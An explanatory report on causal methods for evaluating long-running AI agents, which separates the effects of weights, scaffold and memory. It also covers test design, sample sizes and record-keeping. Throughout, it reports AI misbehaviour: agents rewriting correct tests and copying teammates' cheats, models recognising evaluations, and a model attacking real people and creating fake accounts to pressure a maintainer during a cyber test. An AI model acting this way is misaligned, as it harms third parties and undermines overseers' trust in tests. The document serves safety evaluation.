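An evaluator can attribute a difference between two rates of unsafe action to the weights or the state only by assuming that nothing else differed. Statisticians call an effect *identified* when the data and the stated assumptions are consistent with only one value for it. If an effect is not identified, more data will make the estimate more precise but not more correct.

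Studies of people rest on several assumptions that researchers cannot check in any trial. An evaluator who copies an agent can observe whether some of them hold, but must also assume that the copy is complete.

### One model acting on another's state

The natural direct effect of upgrading from A to B depends on Y(B, M(A)), the rate of unsafe action when B works from A's notes. The equivalent in a study of smoking is a smoker's outcome with a non-smoker's blood pressure. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, point out that an ordinary trial never shows this outcome for anyone, because each person's mediator, such as blood pressure, responds to the treatment they received.

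Researchers usually fill the gap by assuming *cross-world independence*:

Y(b, m) ⊥ M(a), for every value m

Here Y(b, m) is a person's outcome under treatment b with the mediator set to m, M(a) is the value the mediator would take under treatment a, and ⊥ means that neither gives information about the other. Y(b, m) and M(a) belong to different "worlds" because nobody can receive both treatments at once. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes, no physical experiment can ensure this independence. Randomising the mediator as well as the treatment doesn't help, because the trial then no longer shows how the treatment affects the mediator.

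Andrews and Didelez, in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show how the assumption can fail without any sign in the data. Suppose researchers want to know how much of the benefit of knee replacement comes from faster walking, and a gene affects the results. In people who don't have surgery, the gene slows walking but has no separate effect on quality of life. In people who do, it causes worse scarring, which affects quality of life but not walking. Neither group shows any confounding, but the assumption fails because the people who would walk slowly without surgery are the same people who would scar badly with it.

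Robins and Greenland noted that checking the assumption would take a crossover trial without carryover effects, in which each person returns fully to their earlier condition between treatments. Surveys can come fairly close to such a trial. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) suggests giving the same respondents both kinds of task, perhaps weeks apart, but this still assumes that the earlier tasks do not change the later answers.

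An evaluator can run this trial on an agent by having B act on a copy of A's state while A continues with the original. The evaluator can then measure the rate Y(B, M(A)) directly, without assuming cross-world independence. Evaluators still need several histories per model to estimate an average, because A's notes vary from one history to the next.

### The same work for every model

A stressful job may raise a person's blood pressure and also make a heart attack more likely in other ways. Randomly assigning a treatment does not remove such shared causes of the mediator (blood pressure) and the outcome (heart attacks), because nobody randomly assigns the mediator. Researchers measure and adjust for the shared causes they can think of, and readers have to trust that they missed nothing important.

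An agent's users are the most obvious shared cause of its state and its behaviour. A customer with an old, badly maintained project gives the assistant outdated tests to repair, which affects its notes, and later gives it more failing tests, which affects what it does. If A served customers with old projects and B served customers with new ones, comparing their notes would partly measure the difference between the projects.

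Evaluators can prevent this by giving every writer the same stream of tasks and every actor the same test tasks. They also choose which state each actor receives, so a state cannot be linked to a particular kind of test task. But if A's five weeks run in March and B's in May, the documentation they look up online may have changed in between, or the provider may have updated a model that the scaffold uses for summaries. Running the histories in parallel and recording outside sources prevents most such differences.

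### Users who react to the agent

A recorded stream of tasks cannot include users' reactions to a model they were not using. Suppose model B asks for confirmation more often than model A, and some users become impatient. An impatient user tells the assistant to hurry, which the assistant records in its memory, and also words later requests differently. The weights then affect the user's mood, which in turn affects both memory and behaviour. Statisticians call such a variable an exposure-induced confounder.

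Medical studies face the same difficulty. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation*, a study of cardiac arrest, lists the absence of such confounders among its four assumptions and states that the heart's initial rhythm violates this assumption. Ambulance crews record the rhythm after a bystander has begun compressions, so the compressions may already have changed it. The study reports its rhythm-adjusted results only as a conservative lower bound.

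Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) proved in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that measuring the confounder does not solve the problem. To isolate the effect of memory, we need to know how the assistant would behave if its user were in the mood that A produces but its notes were those that would have followed from the mood that B produces. The user's mood therefore has to take one value on one path and a different value on another. The paper calls such a variable a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story.

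Their proof constructs two worlds that agree on every possible experiment but disagree about the effect. In terms of the assistant, it works like this. The assistant notes down that it should hurry whenever its user is impatient. It rewrites the failing test if the user is impatient or the note is present, and half of the time otherwise. The users fall into three equal groups:

| Group | World 1, with A | World 1, with B | World 2, with A | World 2, with B |
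|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Patient | Impatient | Impatient | Impatient |
| One third | Impatient | Patient | Impatient | Patient |
| One third | Impatient | Patient | Patient | Patient |

In both worlds, two thirds of users are impatient with A and one third with B. The assistant rewrites the test 83% of the time with A and 67% with B. Experiments that set the model, the user's mood or the note also give the same results in both worlds.

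Suppose each user's mood stays as it is with A, and only the notes are replaced with those that would have existed under B. In World 1, every user is impatient with exactly one of the models, so either the user or the note always prompts the assistant to rewrite the test, and the rate rises from 83% to 100%. In World 2, one third of users are patient with both models, and the rate stays at 83%. The effect of memory is 17 points in World 1 and zero in World 2, but an experiment that shows each user only one model cannot distinguish the two worlds.

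The example depends on an interaction, because the note makes no difference once the user is already impatient. Avin and colleagues mention that the result does not apply to linear models, in which effects add.

An evaluator can also save a simulated user, run it with A, then restore it with the same random draws and run it with B. Comparing the two runs reveals which row of the table the user belongs to, which ordinary experiments can't do. However, this works only for simulated users, who may not become impatient for the same reasons as real ones.

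### Treating users and memory as one mediator

With real users, the simplest solution is to group them with the memory. The evaluator counts everything outside the current model that the earlier model changed, including the users' habits and the notes, as one *joint mediator*, so no user has to respond to two models at once. This agrees with a general rule that Avin and colleagues derived. When there are no hidden shared causes, experiments can identify an effect along chosen paths if that effect is equivalent to one that switches only arrows leaving the original cause, which here is the weights.

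An ordinary upgrade already has this form. B takes over A's notes and the customers who have spent six weeks with A, so the change in behaviour is the direct effect with the joint mediator, notes and customers together, held fixed. But the indirect effect no longer separates the influence of the notes from that of the customers, so the company can't tell whether clearing the notes would be enough.

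Evaluators who need to estimate the notes' effect can instead show both models the same recorded conversations, including the users' replies, as Goyal and Ray did with scripted histories. This holds the users' reactions fixed and measures only the effect of how each model writes up the same events. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) defines the corresponding effect for studies of people, with the recanting witness held at the level it takes under one of the treatments. The estimate leaves out any harmful notes that B would have acquired by annoying its users. It is therefore a good guide to whether the company should change how the model takes notes, but it doesn't reliably predict how B would behave after six weeks with real customers.

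Longer histories make the effects of weights, scaffold and memory harder to separate, because users react to the agent, the agent updates its notes, and users react again. *Mediation Analysis with Time Varying Exposures and Mediators* (2014) reports that natural effects are often not identified in such settings, even when researchers have measured the confounders.

### Copying the whole state

In studies of people, the direct effect includes every route that does not pass through the chosen mediator. If researchers studying smoking measure blood pressure but not cholesterol, any harm that smoking does through cholesterol counts as direct. Similarly, if a copy of an agent's state is incomplete, any effect that passes through the missing part counts as direct.

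In the invented example, A's rate is 2% on its own state and 10% on B's. Suppose the evaluator copies B's notes but forgets the test files that B changed, and so measures 5% instead of 10%. The indirect effect with A acting falls from 8 points to 3. Subtracting 3 from the total effect of 28 points leaves 25 points for the weights instead of the correct 20.

A real experiment suggests that the error can be much larger. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems from ImpossibleBench, where passing the faulty test requires breaking the rules. Some agents first had access to a teammate's cheat, marked as accepted, and then received a new problem that came with no record of anyone's work. When the new problem followed in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat. In a separate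 experiment, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. The rate was 39% if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had not. Transplanting only the notes would therefore have reproduced 7 points of the 38-point increase, and the rest would have been attributed to something else.

To test a copy, an evaluator can install it on a clean machine with the same model and compare its behaviour with the original agent's. If the two differ more than replays of the original differ from each other, the copy is missing something. The comparison cannot reveal state that both agents share, such as an email account or a remote code repository. To find that state, the evaluator needs a written list of every place the agent can write to.

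### Whether a copied note works like the original

Researchers who set a mediator directly assume *consistency*, which means that the outcome is the same whether the mediator's value arose by itself or someone imposed it. Imai and colleagues explain that the manipulation must not affect the outcome except through the mediator, so participants often must not know about it. People who learn that a researcher is trying to make them anxious may answer differently for that reason alone.

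A copied note is identical to the original, so copying one is a much cleaner manipulation than any available with people. But a model may respond to signs of where the note came from. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as a teammate's work, 84 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 72 of 84 when the record described the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt. Who wrote the cheat made a bigger difference, as agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases and cheats written by the experimenters in 11 of 84. The two sets of cheats may also have differed in content, but evaluators who write harmful memories by hand should not assume that models will treat them like real ones.

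The consistency assumption fails when the transfer itself adds something, such as a message saying that a previous agent did the work. An unfamiliar style does not always violate it. If A finds B's notes hard to follow, a company that switched from B back to A would have the same trouble, so that trouble is part of the indirect effect. One control is to give A the notes from a different run of A on the same tasks, transferred in the same way. If A's behaviour then differs from its behaviour with its own notes by more than chance would explain, the transfer is responsible.

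### Combinations that never occur

We can estimate from records how B would act on A's notes only if the records include cases where B had notes like A's. Statisticians call this requirement positivity or support. Miles remarks in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that it has received too little attention in mediation analysis.

An agent's logs can't literally meet the requirement, because no two memory stores contain exactly the same text. Evaluators have to reduce each store to a few features, such as whether it contains the note about editing tests. Broader features make matching cases easier to find, but they also group very different stores together, so the effect of "having the note" depends on which of those stores an agent has.

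Copying solves the problem of missing cases because the evaluator can create any combination that will run, but the evaluator must still decide which combinations matter. After an upgrade, a new model routinely works from an old model's notes, but an old model works from a new model's notes only if the company reverses the upgrade. An old scaffold may also be unable to read the new scaffold's files. Rates from such combinations can help explain how a failure arises, but they should not be used to forecast how often customers will meet it. Shapley values average over every order of replacement, so they treat these combinations the same as the ones customers will see.

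### Agents that influence one another

Every comparison so far assumes that one agent's behaviour does not depend on which model another agent runs. Imai and colleagues make the same assumption about people and call it *no interference*. It fails for vaccines because a vaccinated person also protects their neighbours, so researchers often assign everyone in a village to the same treatment.

Vaid studied this kind of influence in 17 main experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of which ran GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a file showing its teammates' submitted code, which was labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

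Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it arrived before the acceptance. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when it was labelled "accepted".

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because neighbours worked on the same problem and some problems may make every agent more likely to cheat.

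Suppose a company wants to compare two models, A and B, and gives each to half of a team that shares such a file. In separate teams, A would cheat 5% of the time and B 50%. Once A's agents have read B's accepted cheats, the rates might be 90% and 95%. The company would then measure a difference of 5 points instead of 45, and might conclude that the choice of model hardly affects cheating.

Models also differ in how susceptible they are to interference. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them, so a company that tested only Opus would find no interference.

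Agents in a team can behave differently because of the scaffold rather than because of interference between them. In Vaid's first team experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the opening round, before they had any teammate's work to read. The cause was a sentence in the team's instructions, which are part of the scaffold, saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

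Evaluators can remove interference by running each copy in its own sandbox, but this also removes behaviour that will appear when the agents work together. They can instead treat the team as the unit. Each team then runs one model, and the shared file, which many agents write to, counts as the team's accumulated state. This leaves far fewer independent observations than agents. The network experiment includes 9,167 agent sessions but only 12 networks.

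### Effects through memory that no agent experiences

Evaluators who work with real customers may have to give each assistant a randomly drawn memory state. Miles objects that the interventional effect estimated this way can be large even when memory transmits no effect in any individual case. Miles argues that a measure of mediation should meet a *sharp null criterion*, which requires it to be zero whenever replacing the writer would change nobody's outcome through the mediator.

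Putting numbers on the earlier example of assistants with different permissions shows how badly the criterion can fail:

| Customers | Does A write the note? | Does B write the note? | What the note does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, with locked tests | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Half, with editable tests | No | No | Makes the assistant rewrite the test |

The natural indirect effect is zero when each customer's own notes are used. After the notes are shuffled, half of the assistants with editable tests receive B's note. A quarter of all assistants then rewrite a test, so the interventional indirect effect is 25 percentage points. The counterexample in Miles's proof can come arbitrarily close to 25 points, in either direction.

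Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, give a formula for the gap when the treatment is random and the mediator is either present or absent:

natural − interventional = Cov[M(B) − M(A), Y(B, 1) − Y(B, 0)]

The first term in the covariance is the writer's effect on whether the note exists, and the second is the note's effect on behaviour when B acts. In the example, the writer affects whether the note exists only for customers where the note doesn't change behaviour, so the covariance is −0.25. The gap disappears when the two effects are uncorrelated across customers.

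The same kind of relationship can reverse an effect. *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2022) gives an example in which, on average, the treatment raises the mediator by 0.2 and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.2, yet the indirect effect is −0.2. This could happen if B added notes mainly for customers with whom a note makes the assistant more careful. An evaluator who measured the two average effects separately and multiplied them would get the sign wrong.

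VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated the objection, arguing that an interventional effect would appear without a natural one only in "extremely unusual settings", because the people whose mediator responds to the treatment would have to be completely different from the people whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles replies that researchers who rely on this claim need to state it as an assumption. Even with that assumption, the interventional effect can show that mediation occurs, but it may have the wrong sign.

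Partial separation is also enough to cause problems. Yu and colleagues found reversed signs in simulations with very simple equations. They also reanalysed a housing voucher trial, where the vouchers' total effect on a mental health score was 0.084, but the version of that effect with randomly drawn mediators was only 0.002. They call these estimates purely illustrative because they lacked the restricted data that earlier researchers had used.

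In the example with locked tests, an evaluator could avoid the false effect by shuffling notes only among customers with the same permissions. This requires a record of the permissions, and it isn't guaranteed to work if the models influenced them, for instance because customers locked their tests after B had edited some. Miles proves that taking such a variable into account when drawing the states does not restore the criterion. In response, *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) defines different effects that overcome this limitation.

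With recorded or simulated customers, evaluators can test each state in the setting where a model wrote it, without shuffling. If they do have to shuffle, the test that Yu and colleagues propose is easy to apply. It compares the total effect when every assistant has its own notes with the total effect when assistants swap notes within each model's group. In the example, the first is zero and the second is 25 points. A difference shows that the natural and interventional effects differ, but equal totals do not prove that they agree, because two errors can cancel.

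### What logs alone can support

Sometimes the company has kept only logs, and nobody can run the agents again. Suppose it assigned A and B to customers at random. The logs match the invented example, with the note about editing tests in 10% of A's histories and 50% of B's, and B rewriting correct tests in 60% of episodes with the note and none without it. Random assignment is enough to identify the total effect of 28 points. The direct effect requires more:

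| What the company assumes | Direct effect of replacing A with B |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of models only | −2 to 58 points |
| Also no shared causes of notes and behaviour | −2 to 8 points |
| Also cross-world independence | 4 points |

The last row uses the same formula as the prediction about nicotine-free cigarettes. This gives 60% × 10% + 0% × 90% = 6%, and we then subtract A's own 2%.

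Without cross-world independence, the logs support only a range. Andrews and Didelez reproduce bounds from Robins and Richardson for variables that are either 0 or 1. With p(m) for the share of A's histories at mediator level m, and r(m) for B's rate of rewriting at that level, the bounds are:

Σ max(0, p(m) + r(m) − 1) ≤ Y(B, M(A)) ≤ Σ min(p(m), r(m))

For the company, Y(B, M(A)) lies between 0% and 10%. B never rewrites a test without the note, and A leaves the note in 10% of histories, so B could rewrite a test in at most 10% of them. The rate would be 0% if A left the note only on projects where B would ignore it.

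If notes and behaviour may also have shared causes, the range becomes too wide to be much use. B may have left its notes on exactly the projects where it would have rewritten tests anyway, so removing them would have changed nothing. Imai and colleagues show that with random assignment alone, the range for the indirect effect always includes zero, so we can't tell from the data whether memory made the assistant better or worse. Here that range runs from −30 to 30 points with B as the actor. These ranges are not confidence intervals, and collecting more logs of the same kind would not narrow them.

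A sensitivity analysis asks how badly an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Suppose the company accepts that B never rewrites a correct test without the note. The only unknown is then r, the rate at which B would do so in the histories where A left one:

direct effect = 10% × r − 2%

Under cross-world independence, r is 60%, B's average rate with the note. The direct effect stays positive as long as r is above 20%. The engineers can judge whether A's notes are likely to be on projects where B would follow them less than a third as often as usual.

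Other statistical methods use *proxies*, measured variables that carry information about a hidden one. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) applies such methods when the recanting witness is missing from the data. For example, a company that never recorded its users' patience might use their star ratings and the wording of their messages as proxies. These methods replace the assumption that nothing is hidden with assumptions about how the proxies relate to the hidden variable, which cannot be fully tested from the logs either.

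If the company assigned models by customer type or let customers choose, even the total effect needs adjustment for differences between each model's customers. A few saved snapshots would be more useful than many more logs, because the engineers could measure r directly by running B on a sample of A's stores that contain the note, in copies of the original projects.

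## What can a safety evaluation of a long-running agent conclude?

Suppose the company's coding assistant has now run on model A for six months across 80 separate projects, and the company plans to replace A with model B. Before the switch, its evaluators have to work out whether the assistant will rewrite correct tests more often with B.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The evaluators first write down a question that a single comparison can answer: how much more often will the assistant rewrite a correct test on the day B takes over than it does now? B will inherit A's notes, so the evaluators need the natural direct effect, which was a rise from 2% to 6% in the four-cell example. Before anyone sees a result, they also set the largest rise the company would accept, say 2 percentage points.

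Next they snapshot all 80 projects on the same day. Each snapshot includes the notes, conversation history, files and search index, along with the versions of the scaffold and of every model it calls. They restore a few snapshots with A still acting and check that the copies behave like the originals, because a faulty restoration could look like an effect of the upgrade.

The evaluators write 40 probe tasks in which a correct test fails because of a real defect and the code is read-only, so the assistant should report the problem. A program scores each run by checking whether the test still catches the defect. They also write some tasks in which the test is out of date and the assistant should update it. Without these, an assistant that had stopped editing anything would get a perfect safety score.

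They then run two cells, model A on A's states and model B on A's states. Also running each model with an empty store takes little extra work, because it needs no new histories. It shows how much of the difference between the models depends on the notes.

Testing B on its own states takes the most work, because B would first have to work through months of recorded tasks. The company can skip this cell if its decision concerns only the day of the switch. But the answer will go out of date as B adds its own notes, which raised the rate from 6% to 30% in the four-cell example. Repeating the probes on new snapshots every two weeks after the switch would catch such a rise early.

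### How many runs and how many histories

The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of independent runs that each model needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (two-sided), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 2% and 6%, n is about 370.

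Probes on the same history are not independent, because if one copy of a project contains the harmful note, all 40 copies do. The within-history correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if the history makes no difference and 1 if every probe on a history has the same outcome. With m probes per history:

independent runs = total runs / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If ρ is 0.2, then 20 histories with 40 probes each make 800 runs, but they are worth only 800 / 8.8, or about 91, independent ones. Adding probes soon stops helping, because a history is never worth more than 1/ρ independent runs, which is 5 here. To reach 370, the evaluators would need roughly the following:

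| Probes per history | Independent runs per history | Histories per model | Total runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 370 | 370 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 105 | 1,050 |
| 40 | 4.5 | 82 | 3,280 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 75 | – |

These figures assume that each model works from a separate set of histories. In this evaluation both models act on copies of the same states, so some of the variation between projects cancels out and fewer histories are needed. In the four-cell example, where A leaves the harmful note in 10% of histories, a comparison with 40 probes per history needs about 180 histories per model if the sets are separate, but about 76 in total if they are shared.

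The company's 80 projects are therefore just enough. A typical result would be a rise of 4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7. That would show that the upgrade makes the assistant less safe, but not that the rise exceeds the company's limit of 2 points. If the evaluators wrongly treated all the runs as independent, they would get an interval of 3 to 5 points and conclude that the rise exceeds the limit.

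With only 20 of these projects, there would be a 12% chance that none contained the note. In that case, both models would score zero in all 1,600 runs, and more probes would not change that.

### When nothing goes wrong

If an agent never misbehaves in 300 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be close to 1%, because an agent with that rate would get through 300 runs without misbehaving about 5% of the time. At that rate, an assistant that meets 100 such failing tests a week would rewrite about one a week. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 runs. The number of histories tested limits the conclusion in the same way. If 20 histories contain no harmful note, up to 14% of all histories could still contain one.

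Showing that an upgrade is acceptable can take more runs than showing that it is harmful. If both models have a true rate of 2%, the evaluators need about 600 independent runs per model for an 80% chance of showing that the upgrade raises the rate by less than 2 percentage points.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had targeted real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says this happened in 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge, across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to the company's Claude Mythos 5 model, which made 43 of the runs. The other models account for the remaining one, in 79 runs.

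The rate is therefore about 21% for Mythos 5 (interval 11–35%) and 1% for the rest (0.2–7%), and the overall figure of 8% describes neither. Someone who tried the challenge only five times with Mythos 5 would have a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### What does not carry over

An evaluation covers the histories, scaffold, users and tasks it sampled. Extending its result to a longer history is risky because the effect of memory can grow with its size, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues found. A trend fitted to monthly snapshots would not have predicted the sudden change in the customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues followed. More broadly, the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even over months. The company's result should therefore have an expiry date, and it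 should expire sooner if the model, scaffold or kind of work changes.

Running the old snapshots in a new version of the scaffold tests only how the assistant uses its existing notes. A change in how it writes notes appears only in later sessions, so the evaluators have to test again after the assistant has worked in the new scaffold for a while.

Synthetic histories can give very different violation rates from real ones. In the tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, several memory designs had much higher rates in the invented workplaces than on the real Enron mailboxes. The tasks differed too, so no fixed ratio would convert a synthetic rate into a real one. Evaluators who must rely on synthetic histories can run the same probes on a few real histories to measure the difference.

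The last difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose the assistant recognises a share q of the probes and always behaves safely in those. If it otherwise acts as it does in real work, then:

rate in real work = measured rate / (1 − q)

If the assistant recognised 60% of the probes and never misbehaved on those, a measured rate of 2% would mean a rate of 5% in real work. Snapshots of real projects may make probes harder to recognise, because the assistant sees months of genuine work. But they may also reveal the test, for example if the notes mention a server that the sandbox cannot reach.

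However, recognising a test does not always make a model safer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the UK AISI challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, but the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

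The formula above would be wrong for Mythos 5, because the model attacked while reasoning that it was in a test. An evaluator can learn more by varying the signs of a test, such as placeholder names or a missing network, and measuring how the rate changes.

### Clearing the memory and running the work again

Knowing which component caused a behaviour does not settle how to stop it. Suppose the company has used B for some months, and the assistant now rewrites correct tests in 30% of probes with its memory and 0% without it. Clearing the memory will stop the behaviour today, but the same weights and scaffold may produce the harmful notes again. A clear-and-rerun test measures how likely that is:

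1. Copy the agent and clear everything it has accumulated, including summaries, search indexes and changes to files.
2. Run the probes to confirm that the behaviour has gone.
3. Give the copy the same recorded stream of tasks as the first time, with the same model and scaffold.
4. Take a snapshot after each week of work and run the probes on it.
5. Repeat the whole rerun several times with new random draws.
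6. Repeat it again with one thing changed, such as the model, the scaffold's rule for taking notes, or the outdated tests in the task stream.

If the behaviour returns in most of the reruns, clearing the memory is only a temporary fix. The reruns in step 6 then show which change would last. For instance, if the notes stay harmless after the outdated tests are removed, the company can keep the model and the scaffold and clean up its tests.

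If the behaviour never returns, the original notes may have come from an unlikely event, or from something missing from the recording, such as a user's reaction to the assistant. Too few reruns could also miss the behaviour. In the four-cell example, B writes the harmful note in half of its histories, so a single rerun would miss it half the time, while five reruns would all miss it only 3% of the time. For a note that appears in 10% of histories, evaluators would need 29 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

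The weekly snapshots also show whether clearing the memory regularly would be enough. If B is equally likely to write the note in any week, and half of its histories contain the note after five weeks, the chance is about 13% per week. If the company cleared the memory every week, the rate of rewriting would reach about 8% by the end of each week (60% of 13%) instead of 30% after five. The company would also lose any useful notes the assistant had made. Weekly clearing would help little with a model like Claude Sonnet 5, which wrote harmful notes after only one session of outdated tests.

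Some remedies work whichever component is at fault. Making the test files read-only, for example, would stop the assistant from rewriting them. But the assistant might then switch the test off in a configuration file, so the probes should check whether strangers can still get in.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the institute's work on sandboxing and monitoring after the incident, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute also investigated the model's alignment, which the paper treats as a separate contributor to the incident. The better sandbox protects outsiders during tests, but it doesn't protect a company that uses the same model elsewhere.

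### What laboratories and evaluators did in 2026

The model and its surroundings both contributed to the UK AISI incident. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it, although UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. The simulated reruns by Järviniemi and colleagues are close to the replays and model swaps described earlier, because they re-create a situation and compare how different models act in it. Mythos 5 had nine events in 43 runs, while the other models had one in 79. This difference also suggests that the weights had a large effect, provided that the models had similar scaffolds.

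Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. To separate the influence of the instructions from that of the environment, evaluators could rerun the same tasks in a closed copy of the network, with and without the false statement. If the attacks stopped without the statement, the instructions would have been a necessary part of the cause.

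These investigations concern the model and the test environment, not memory built up over weeks. Each UK AISI run was a separate attempt at one challenge, so there was probably little accumulated state to examine. Anthropic's account of the Claude Code complaints, which partly concerned lost session history, is more relevant to long-running agents, but it explains poor performance, not unsafe behaviour. So far, the state transplants and controlled memory ablations seem to come from research papers, not incident investigations.

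Evaluators have also begun to assess the agents that AI companies use internally. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot considered the risk, over a four-week window, that agents inside these companies could start to operate without permission. A later assessment of agents that keep notes for months could find a different risk even if the companies had not changed their models.

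Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* separates pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Harmful notes in an agent's memory could trigger such misalignment, and tests with an empty memory would miss it.

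In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They called the review relatively lightweight, based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no experiments of their own. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

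An agent that is safe mainly because it lacks some ability may become unsafe after an upgrade. It may even become unsafe over months of work with the same weights, because scaffold and memory also affect what an agent can do, as Wu and colleagues found with their game-playing agent. A safety argument based on limited capability therefore has to include tests of the agent with its best available scaffold and a well-developed memory.

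### What to save for later

All of these tests depend on records that the company must make before anything goes wrong. Mahale sets out twelve requirements for a record that would allow evaluators to attribute a decision to its causes. The most important ones for the coding assistant are these:

| What to save | Why evaluators need it |
|---|---|
| The order and type of every step, including each memory read and write | To find which session wrote an entry and which later sessions used it |
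| The inputs and outputs of every step | To replay a run with one thing changed |
| The exact model, software and hardware behind each call | To tell a silent model update or a server difference from an effect of memory |
| The source of each random draw | To give the altered run the same luck as the original |
| Outside information that a tool read, and when | To avoid comparing runs that saw different versions of a web page |
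| Whether each tool's effects can be undone | To avoid sending an email or deploying code again during a replay |

Recording the source of the random draws costs nothing if the developer builds it in from the start, but nobody can add it afterwards. Storing the model's probabilities for each token is the most expensive of the twelve requirements, and estimates are still possible without it, though less precise. Mahale derived the requirements from what the estimation methods need, and no company has yet tried to meet them.

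The list covers the record of one run. For an agent that works for months, evaluators also need regular snapshots of its notes and files, with an extra one before every change of model or scaffold. They could in principle reconstruct an earlier state from logs of each memory write, but one missing write would make every later reconstructed state wrong.

Old records can become useful long after anyone expected to need them. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across that set and found the fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. The review found no further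 cases of similar severity. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it could not have found the January incident.

### What European law requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act bear directly on such records. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. An ordinary coding assistant would usually not be high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants or assesses their credit could be.

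| Article | Main requirement | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 73 | The provider must report serious incidents and investigate them | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | The deployer must explain certain decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the later dates for Article 12. The first date applies to uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, and the second to products covered by Annex I. The amendment attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

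*Article 12*, as quoted on the European Commission's page, requires logs that provide traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. Mahale points out that it specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, the provider decides how detailed the logs are, and they need not show which note or model call led to a decision. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to specify the details, but its request only refers them back to Article 12. A draft standard on logging was open for comment until 20 August 2026, but its text is not public.

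Providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, and providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. So a description of how the agent works could outlast the record of what it did by more than nine years. Mahale would keep both for ten years, but notes that this may conflict with data protection law, which limits how long companies can store personal data.

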